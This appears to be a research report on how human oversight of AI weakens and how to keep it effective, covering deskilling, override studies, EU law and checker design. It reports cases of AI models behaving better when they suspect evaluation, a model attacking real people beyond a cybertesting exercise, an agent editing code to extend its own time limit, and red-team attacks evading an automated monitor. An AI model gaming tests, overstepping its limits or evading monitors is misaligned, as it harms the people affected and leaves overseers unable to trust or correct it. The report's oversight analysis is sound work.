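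In the later period of the study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, compared with 22.4% without it and 28.4% before they had any AI. If the AI helped, something else must have lowered detection in both kinds of examination. Doctors may have paid less attention even with the AI on, but a change in patients or workload would have had the same effect.

Two other studies found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise disappeared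 after the researchers accounted for which doctors had done the examinations.

The trial can't rule out a modest loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the estimate's range of uncertainty includes a fall to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors also did few examinations in the last phase.

The two studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their performance was measured, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary. If so, the cause may have been attention more than skill, since doctors who had forgotten how to recognise an adenoma would probably not recover as soon as they stopped using AI.

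A third study complicates this explanation. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 53 doctors who performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. Like the Polish doctors, they worked without AI while it was still in use around them. Yet doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. All of them worked at a single centre, and the research team included developers of the AI, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out. The doctors might also have improved through ordinary practice over the three years, which could have hidden some harm caused by the AI.

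AI may even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later scored better on quality measures, though the study covered only six doctors.

The Polish result is therefore a reason to monitor how doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't prove that AI makes them worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, similarly concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such harm is. These studies measured how well doctors find growths on their own, but didn't test whether doctors became worse at noticing growths the AI had missed.

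## When does a weaker human check do harm?

A weaker human check does little harm when the AI is better at the task than the person and its mistakes are small, because many of the corrections people stop making would have been mistakes. It can do a lot of harm when a few errors are far more serious than the rest, even if the AI makes fewer errors overall. It can also leave nobody able to take responsibility for a decision or to stop a system that is pursuing the wrong goal.

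### The case that little is lost

Adding a human to a good AI often makes the results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured how well people, an AI and the two together did the same task. In over 95% of the combinations, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, much as a human in the loop does.

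The human-AI combinations did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64, but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better. The table gives the results for this second comparison, with positive values favouring the combination.

| Experiments | Combination against the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | 0.19 |
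| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | 0.46 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, though results on these tasks were clearly better than on decisions. The evidence is stronger for a gain on tasks where people outperformed the AI. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task may also be good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, human checks will raise accuracy on fewer tasks as AI improves.

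Newer systems haven't changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and pool 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI combinations again beat people alone (0.53) but did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The comparison is also demanding, because an employer has to choose between the human and the AI before knowing which will do better. Combinations did better when people and AI did different parts of the work, though those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

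### What happens when people overrule an AI

Professionals often overrule an AI for poor reasons. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. Yet the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them, as Moehring explains in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (2025). (It was an image classifier, not a generative model.)

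The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as separate evidence, although it came from the same X-ray. Suppose a shadow on the X-ray makes pneumonia twice as likely as not, and both the radiologist's judgment and the AI's prediction are based on it. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice puts the odds at 4 to 1 (80%) instead of 2 to 1 (67%). Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the prediction was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either a human or the AI alone, rather than to a human with the AI's help.

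*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied judges who decide whether defendants should stay in jail until trial. When they overrode a risk-scoring algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% were both more accurate and fairer. Most overrides were no better than random. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, judges rejected 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk ones. The judges knew things the algorithm did not take into account, such as details of the current charges and the defendant's mental health, but most of them evidently did not use this information to make better decisions.

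*Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) tested GPT-4 in real hiring. The researchers randomly assigned each of 697 applications for teaching fellowships in rural Ghana to be graded by humans, by humans who saw GPT-4's grades, or by GPT-4 alone. The grades decided who could come to an interview day, where the interviewers didn't know which method had selected each person.

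When humans graded alone, 14.9% of applicants got a job. Using GPT-4 alone raised that share by 10.9 percentage points. Having human graders who could see GPT-4's grades raised it by only 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. When these graders' first grade differed from GPT-4's, their final grade still differed 80.6% of the time.

This result is weaker evidence against letting people override an AI than it looks, because GPT-4 was also a more generous grader. It passed about 89% of applicants on to interviews, while the humans passed 59%, and more interviews led to more hires. Awuah and colleagues therefore also compared the 50 or so applicants with the highest grades under each method. Of those chosen by humans alone, 31.9% received an offer. The rate was 17.4 percentage points higher for GPT-4 alone and 8.2 points higher for humans with its help. GPT-4 was probably better than unaided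 graders at picking people who would interview well, but the gap between GPT-4 alone and the assisted graders is small enough that it could be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't show who became a good teacher.

If most overrides are no better than random, a reviewer who gets bored and stops making them may do less harm than a diligent one. The evidence on judges comes closest to showing this, and the pooled experiments also suggest it. But these results are averages, which can improve even while the worst mistakes continue.

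### When fewer errors do more harm

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. One error does 1,000 units of harm and the other 99 do 1 unit each. A human catches half of the errors. Later the AI improves and makes only 20 errors, still including the severe one, but the human has relaxed and catches only a tenth of them.

| | Before | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the AI makes | 100 | 20 |
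| Severe errors among them | 1 | 1 |
| Share the human catches | 50% | 10% |
| Errors that get through | 50 | 18 |
| Expected cost | 549.5 | 917.1 |

The expected costs are:

- before: 0.5 × (1,000 + 99) = 549.5
- later: 0.9 × (1,000 + 19) = 917.1

Nearly two-thirds fewer errors get through, but the harm rises by two-thirds, so this would look like a success to anyone who counted only errors.

The result depends on severe errors not becoming rarer along with ordinary ones. If they also fell by four-fifths, there would be 0.2 severe errors per 1,000 decisions on average, and the later harm would be 0.9 × (200 + 19.8) ≈ 198, far below the original. If severe errors fall by more than about 41%, the improvement in the AI outweighs the human's inattention.

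The example also assumes that the human is no better at catching severe errors than trivial ones. If the human still caught half of the severe errors, the later cost would be 500 + 17.1 = 517.1, slightly less than before. People might well notice a disaster more readily than a typo, but most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so this isn't safe to assume.

Careful reviewers also reject some good decisions. If the human had kept catching half of the errors, the later cost would have been 509.5, which is 407.6 less than with the relaxed check. If this care also meant wrongly rejecting 7% of the 980 right decisions, at a cost of 1 each, it would add about 69, so the careful check would still be well worth having. But if the severe error were an ordinary one, the careful check would stop only eight more errors than the relaxed one, each costing 1, and would still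 wrongly reject about 69 good decisions. In that case, the people who say that little is lost are right, and the reviewer should relax.

So the disagreement is largely about how severe errors change as AI improves, and there is little direct evidence on that. That evidence accumulates slowly with use. If an AI makes one severe error per 1,000 decisions on average, a batch of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing none. If the rate falls to one in 5,000, the chance is about 82%. A clean batch is therefore only about twice as likely with the safer AI, so it is weak grounds for relaxing the check.

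Errors can also be severe because they happen together. An AI that gets 2% of 1,000 decisions wrong independently will make around 20 errors almost every time. An AI with a 2% chance of a flaw that spoils every decision has the same average, but makes either no errors or 1,000. A large group of human reviewers is less likely to fail all at once because its members disagree so much. In the Ghanaian experiment, two human graders gave the same answer the same grade only 44% of the time, while GPT-4's repeated grades matched about 80% of the time. Consistency is usually good, but if one model screens applicants for every employer and undervalues a certain kind of person, that person has nowhere else to apply.

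### Answering for a decision

Another objection to weaker checks is that someone must answer for the decision, whether or not that person makes it more accurate. Algorithms can weaken this responsibility even when a person signs off on the decision. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. The results fit the idea that judges worry less about a mistake when they can point to a recommendation.

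More public pressure may not improve judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior soon returned to normal, and the rate of pretrial misconduct changed little.

The main argument for human responsibility should therefore be that it gives the people affected someone to appeal to, not that it makes decisions more accurate. A hearing doesn't help a defendant, though, if the judge has stopped questioning the risk score.

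A superficial human check can be worse than openly having none. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reviews evidence that people are more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, partly because they assume the human can explain the decision, correct it or take the blame. If a doctor approves an AI's diagnosis without really checking it, patients may trust it more even though it is no more accurate. If they knew that no one had really checked it, they might ask for a second opinion.

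### Stopping a system with the wrong aims

The errors discussed so far are failed attempts to do the task. An AI could also do harm because its training gave it the wrong aim. An agent that learned to pass tests by any means might write good software for months, then disable a safety feature once that became the easiest way to pass. Its earlier record would have been a poor guide to what it would do next, because honest work had been the easiest way to pass until then.

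People who want to relax human checks often cite an AI's good behavior, but this is weaker evidence that the AI can be trusted if it behaves better when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that in 96% of the runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Considering the possibility does not mean that the model believed it or behaved differently because of it.

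Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful aims, and that such a model would misbehave in 20% of tests if it suspected nothing. It would get through 20 independent tests without misbehaving only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰), whereas a well-intentioned model always would. After 20 clean tests, the chance that the model has harmful aims falls from 10% to about 0.1%. Now suppose that a harmful model would recognise 96% of the tests and behave perfectly in those. It would misbehave in only 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.8% of tests, and get through all 20 about 85% of the time. The same clean record then lowers the chance of harmful aims only to:

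(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

This is close to the worst case, and the evidence on what models do is mixed. Studies cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found little effect on behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a wrong description made it do worse.

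A small experiment on a newer model found a large effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying the task belonged to a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". For the previous version, the rates were 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line hinted at what the test was for.

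Anthropic's own audits suggest that such effects may be common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, signs inside Mythos 5.2 linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

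*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may think its actions have no real consequences. This seems to have contributed to a serious incident in July 2026, when UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

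In one case, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through the software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief that it was in a test can't fully excuse what it did. The incident also shows that a very capable model can still make severe errors, although one test without the usual safeguards can't show whether such errors are becoming rarer.

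Records from real use avoid some of these problems, and Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that such records may sometimes be more reassuring than tests. But they mostly cover ordinary work, so they can't show what a model would do in a situation that has never come up, such as its first chance to disable the system that monitors it.

Even a poor human check can help guard against an AI system with the wrong aims, because the system is likely to act on them more than once. If a reviewer catches a tenth of harmful actions and the system attempts 20, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%. Catching one may be enough if the reviewer can shut the system down and someone investigates. The calculation assumes that the reviewer's chances of noticing each action are independent, so it fails if the harmful actions all look innocent in the same way. The catch may also come too late if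 the first harmful action is irreversible.

Automated checks can do much of this work, and one was far better than Anthropic's paid testers at stopping dangerous commands. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. People who stop checking because software now does it may be relying on a safeguard that is getting weaker.

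### From single decisions to a whole society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that replacing people with AI could be harmful overall even if each replacement looked sensible and no AI had harmful aims. They point out that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so people can influence them by refusing to cooperate, as well as by voting and choosing what to buy.

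As AI takes over these roles, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. Losses of influence can reinforce one another. If most income comes from AI instead of wages, for example, a government depends less on ordinary taxpayers, and the companies that own the AI have more money to influence the law. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could eventually lose nearly all their influence, perhaps permanently, without any sudden takeover.

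An example shows how reasonable choices could add up to this. Suppose each of 1,000 organisations can save 100 by replacing its decision-makers with AI. Each replacement slightly weakens human influence everywhere, which costs every organisation 0.2. An organisation that switches gains 100 − 0.2 = 99.8, whatever the others do. But if all switch, each gains 100 and loses 1,000 × 0.2 = 200. A reviewer who examined each decision separately would have approved them all, because no single decision caused the loss.

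The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured whether human influence is falling in this way. The weakest step in the argument may be the inference that people lose influence when the economy stops needing them. Few employers need pensioners, but pensioners have considerable political power in many countries because they vote. People could similarly keep their votes and property in an economy that no longer needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these rights might not last long if the people who have them had nothing else to bargain with.

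Competition may protect people, since a company that treats its customers badly can lose them to one that offers a human. Some people choose humans, including many who wanted emotional support. But competition only protects people while companies depend on human customers, and it also pushes companies to replace their staff. A company that keeps its human reviewers when its rivals don't has to charge more or earn less.

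Governments can change those incentives by requiring every company in an industry to keep people in certain roles, so that none loses business by keeping them. In the example, a rule that stopped all 1,000 organisations from switching would leave each of them 100 better off than if they all switched. But a company can obey such a rule by employing people who approve everything. Lawmakers may also become less willing to enforce the rule as they come to depend on the same AI.

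People can also reverse course if the results are bad. The bail judges changed how they used an algorithm before an election and changed back soon afterwards. But they were still doing the job and had the power to decide. Going back is harder for an organisation that has dismissed its experts, or whose remaining staff may have lost the skill to do the work. Someone also has to notice that things have gone wrong, and a society that has stopped checking may notice late.

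## Which rules and designs keep human oversight working?

Human oversight is more likely to work when an organisation measures how many errors its checkers catch, gives them fewer cases to judge, and doesn't rely on them to stay alert. European law gives people a right to human involvement in some important decisions and requires companies to make oversight possible, but it doesn't set the share of errors that overseers must catch. The evidence for most alternative designs is thin, because researchers have rarely compared them on the same task.

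### What European law requires

*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right, in Article 22, covers decisions that have legal effects or affect someone to a similar degree, such as the refusal of a loan. It doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

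The rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so if a clerk approves every refusal that a computer produces, the organisation can argue that the rule doesn't apply. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. The bureau calculated credit scores automatically, and lenders then decided whom to lend to. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the court accepted that lenders drew "strongly" on the scores, so that someone with a low score was almost certain to be turned down. It held that producing such a score was itself an automated decision, even though the lender made the final one.

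British law now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*. Rubber-stamping should not count as meaningful involvement under this definition, but it leaves open how much the human has to do.

Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights campaign group EDRi, reports that a draft by the member states dropped a proposal to weaken the article. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and must next negotiate with the European Parliament.

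*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act goes further for systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and law enforcement. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

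None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses named in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

### Can people do what the law assumes?

Both articles assume that a person who can intervene will usually know when to. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and concluded that this assumption was mostly wrong. Some of the policies restrict solely automated decisions, and some leave the final decision to a human. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight, by which they mean that the overseer can override the algorithm, understands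 how it works and doesn't depend on it too much.

Green found little evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Most high-stakes government algorithms already leave the final decision to a person, but people tend to override them in the wrong cases. Explanations often make people trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check, so a law that asks overseers to remain aware of the bias may do little to prevent it. In London, police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

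Green's more serious charge is that the rules make matters worse by legitimising systems that people can't oversee. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the official who reviews its output, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Green's example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court praised such tools for improving decisions, yet upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Scores can't improve sentences if they may only confirm what judges would have done anyway.

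Green would therefore shift the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the case. That seems a better test than whether a human is present. Its weakness is that if the evidence shows officials override an algorithm badly, the agency can't use it with oversight, and the same officials go on deciding without it. Most of the bail judges who overrode a risk score did worse than the score, so keeping it from them would not obviously protect defendants.

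The usual reply to Green is that requiring human oversight still gives people someone to hold responsible and somewhere to appeal, whether or not it improves accuracy.

 

The reply is sound, but neither benefit requires a human to approve each decision. Appeals need a person who can change the result afterwards, and whoever chose the system could be held responsible for it. Passi and Singh (2026) warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that users of AI agents risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Holding such a person responsible doesn't give anyone a reason to fix the system.

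Appeals also miss most errors, because the people affected have to know that something went wrong and have time to pursue it. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 50 of 1,000 applicants. If one in ten of those 50 people appeals, and the reviewer corrects half of the refusals appealed, only two or three are corrected. Appeals matter a great deal to those people, but they can't replace a check on the whole system.

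### A test with professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). In the experiment, 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants, 12 times each. Human resources professionals chose whom to hire, and banking professionals chose whom to lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had picked did well.

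About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

People followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those using the fair AI showed no such preference, and those using the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove nationality bias.

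Yet people ignored much of both AIs' advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, people chose the stronger one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, and as a group they earned no more with AI than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The overseers rejected so much advice that they lost the benefit of the AI's accuracy, but they still followed enough of it for the AI's bias to affect their choices.

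The experiment is a fair test of whether adding a professional is enough to prevent discrimination, but it tests less well whether professionals could prevent it. Their pay depended on the applicants' performance, not on correcting bias. The generic AI was also more accurate than the fair one (about 91–92% versus 84.5%, though the researchers had no separate data to test either on), so following it could have raised their pay. In interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving overseers that guidance and data on their own performance and possible biases.

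### The human overseer as reassurance

A human overseer can make people more willing to accept an AI even if the overseer catches no errors. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked people in the UK to choose between systems that used different mixes of humans and AI to process visas and parking permits. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* reports 2,143 participants. More human involvement tended to raise acceptance, but people preferred less of it for parking permits when officials had a lot of discretion, perhaps because they didn't want their permits to depend on an official's whim.

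Human involvement did little to make up for an AI's faults. People still objected to systems that were inaccurate or expensive, and they preferred ones with a right of appeal. This suggests that a human overseer doesn't simply make people overlook bad performance. But these participants read how accurate each system was, which a real visa applicant rarely knows.

Trust also depends on how people imagine the human's role. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated how much they trusted the source of a comment. The average was 2.93 when the label named only AI, 3.06 for "AI+Human", 3.39 for "Human+AI" and 3.69 for a human alone. Chance could explain the difference between the first two, so a human who seems to come second may add little reassurance. Expertise doesn't always help either. In *Ties of Trust* (2025), people trusted a tool for analysing political speeches more when humans checked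 it, but hearing that the checkers were data journalists did not raise their ratings of its accuracy. One participant thought journalists were sometimes biased.

These studies measured acceptance and trust, not errors. Overseers may be reassured in a similar way, since people are more willing to use a forecast when they can adjust it even slightly. In-Mind argues that an organisation should first decide what its overseer is for, such as catching errors or hearing appeals, and then design the job around that purpose. An organisation that advertises human review could also publish how many errors its reviewers catch.

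### What the designs cost

Some designs work only if people want to check, and many people say they do. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants chose to verify the AI's work in 58.7% of 392 trials, rejected its help in 29.1% and delegated fully in 12.2%. Even when they rated their trust as high, they kept some control 79.3% of the time. But people who choose to verify may not do it well, and in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly used an AI system for reviewing research said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checks. That system's mandatory checkpoints at least prevent users from skipping the review entirely.

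| Design | Main cost | Does it depend on the overseer wanting to check? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgement first | A person has to work through every case | Partly, because they can still enter a careless answer |
| Planting known errors | Reviewers' time and more false alarms | Less, because the employer can see what they miss |
| Paying for accuracy and giving feedback | Money, and the work of establishing the right answers | It gives them a reason to want to |
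| Asking about fewer, larger decisions | A bad approval can let more harm through | Yes |
| Having the AI ask when unsure | Interruptions and delay | Not to find the problem, but they must answer carefully |
| Automated checks that pass on doubtful cases | Computing costs, and some wrongly blocked actions | Only for the cases passed on |
| Practice without AI | The AI's help on those cases | No, if the employer schedules it |

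### Finding out what the checker can catch

A person who records an answer before seeing the AI's can't simply copy it. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, a person working alone is right on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases:

- the AI is wrong and the person is right in 50 × 0.80 = 40
- the AI is right and the person is wrong in 950 × 0.20 = 190

The person and the AI disagree in 230 cases, which include 40 of the AI's 50 errors, so reviewing those cases could catch most of its errors. But if the person always insisted on their own answer, they would correct 40 errors and introduce 190. The organisation therefore needs a good way to settle disagreements, such as asking a specialist. Reviewing disagreements also catches fewer errors if the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

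The evidence for having people record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer is mixed. The graders in Ghana recorded their own grades first, and when GPT-4 disagreed, their final grade usually still differed from GPT-4's, even though GPT-4 alone seemed to choose better candidates. Recchia and colleagues' participants also gave their own estimates first, and still became more confident in wrong answers after researching them. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer straight away, so they can't show whether recording a judgement first helped.

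An employer can plant errors in an AI's work to measure what share of errors a reviewer catches. If the reviewer finds 2 real errors in 1,000 actions but catches only a tenth of the planted ones, the AI has probably made about 2/0.1 = 20 errors. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Catching a mistyped figure, for example, is weak evidence that a reviewer would notice a subtle legal mistake.

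Measuring a reviewer's catch rate reliably takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 50 out of 100, the true catch rate is probably between about 40% and 60%. Planting 100 errors at ten a month takes ten months, though an employer could reach that number much sooner by pooling results across a team.

Planting errors may also keep people attentive. If 20 of 1,000 actions are wrong, adding 20 planted errors halves the odds that any one action is fine. A reviewer who wants to catch both real and planted errors should then need only half as much evidence to object. In visual search, a similar method helped people find more of the rare targets but caused more false alarms. The employer must make sure that a missed planted error does no harm, as Anthropic did when it tested its paid reviewers.

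Payment and feedback together roughly doubled the share of a chatbot's wrong answers that people rejected, though in another experiment a small bonus without feedback had no effect. Participants in a study by Gaudeul and colleagues complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Such feedback is much harder to give on hiring decisions than on puzzles. The choice of what to reward also matters, because a bonus for every error found encourages people to reject good work, and a bonus for speed encourages them to approve everything.

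### Giving people less to check

People seem to think harder about a whole plan than about a single step. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission to act. A task may have only one plan, which may take a few minutes to read, but it can have dozens of permission requests.

The difference doesn't show that people catch 13 times as many dangerous actions in plans. Users may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach or because the AI misunderstood them, and a plan contains more to dislike. To compare the two as safeguards, researchers would have to plant the same dangerous step in both and count how often people stop it.

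An agent can also depart from an approved plan. Passi and Singh describe The AI Scientist, a system that was supposed to stop if an experiment ran too long. When its experiments exceeded the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making them run faster. Someone who had read only the plan would have missed this. They also point out that a pause button doesn't help users who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. Approving a plan therefore works best when something else, such as software, enforces the plan's limits while the agent works.

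Agents can reduce the burden further by asking for help only when they are unsure. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Anthropic's coding agent pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. If answering a question takes $1 of a person's time and would prevent a $200 error, the agent should ask whenever the chance of that error is above 1/200, or 0.5%. But an agent may put the chance at 0.1% when it is really 10%, and carry on without asking, just as a robotaxi with no operator on board will drive into a flood it takes for a passable road. An agent with the wrong aims might also choose not to ask.

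Radiologists were less accurate when they saw the AI's uncertain predictions, so it may be better to send uncertain cases to a person without the AI's prediction.

Automated checks don't depend on the agent's own uncertainty. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of financial staff who concentrate on transactions that an AI has flagged as high-risk. Suppose 20 of 1,000 actions are wrong, and a check flags 89% of the wrong ones and 5% of the harmless ones. A person then reviews about 67 actions, 18 wrong and 49 harmless, so 27% of the actions they see are wrong instead of 2%. They have much less to read, and errors are common enough to keep them alert.

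However, the person never sees the two errors that the check missed. If they also approve half of the wrong actions it flagged, about nine more errors get through that the check could have blocked by itself. When a mistaken block does little harm, it is safer to have the check block flagged actions automatically, without asking a person.

Anthropic's check mostly works this way. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product goes back to asking the user for approval. The most troublesome sessions therefore get the kind of review that the paid testers did badly, although the repeated blocks should at least warn the user that something is wrong. The check refuses some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, whatever the user says. The user can get around this only by leaving the mode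 that uses the check or running the command personally.

The testers' block rate fell as sessions went on, while the check's stayed flat. But the check can fail in ways that a tired person wouldn't. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it with invented misbehaviour designed to get past it. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were more malicious than ordinary work, so 7% isn't the miss rate in everyday use. As AI systems become harder to monitor, an organisation that relies on such a check should also have people examine a random sample of what it allows.

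### Keeping the skill to check

An employer can have staff do some of the work without AI so that they remain able to judge the AI's work. The colonoscopy studies only weakly support this design, because the Polish doctors' results got worse even though they still did some examinations without AI. Regular practice evidently doesn't guarantee that people keep their skills, or at least their attention.

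Practice without AI on real cases leads to more mistakes when the AI helps. If the AI caused the gap of about three percentage points between the Polish doctors' later examinations with and without it, a hospital that did 100 of every 1,000 examinations without AI would miss growths in about three more patients. Old cases with known answers avoid this problem and allow feedback, though people may take them less seriously. The hospital could also use the results without AI to see whether its doctors were getting worse, which it might not otherwise learn until the system failed.

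### Utah's prescribing pilot, and how much a sample can show

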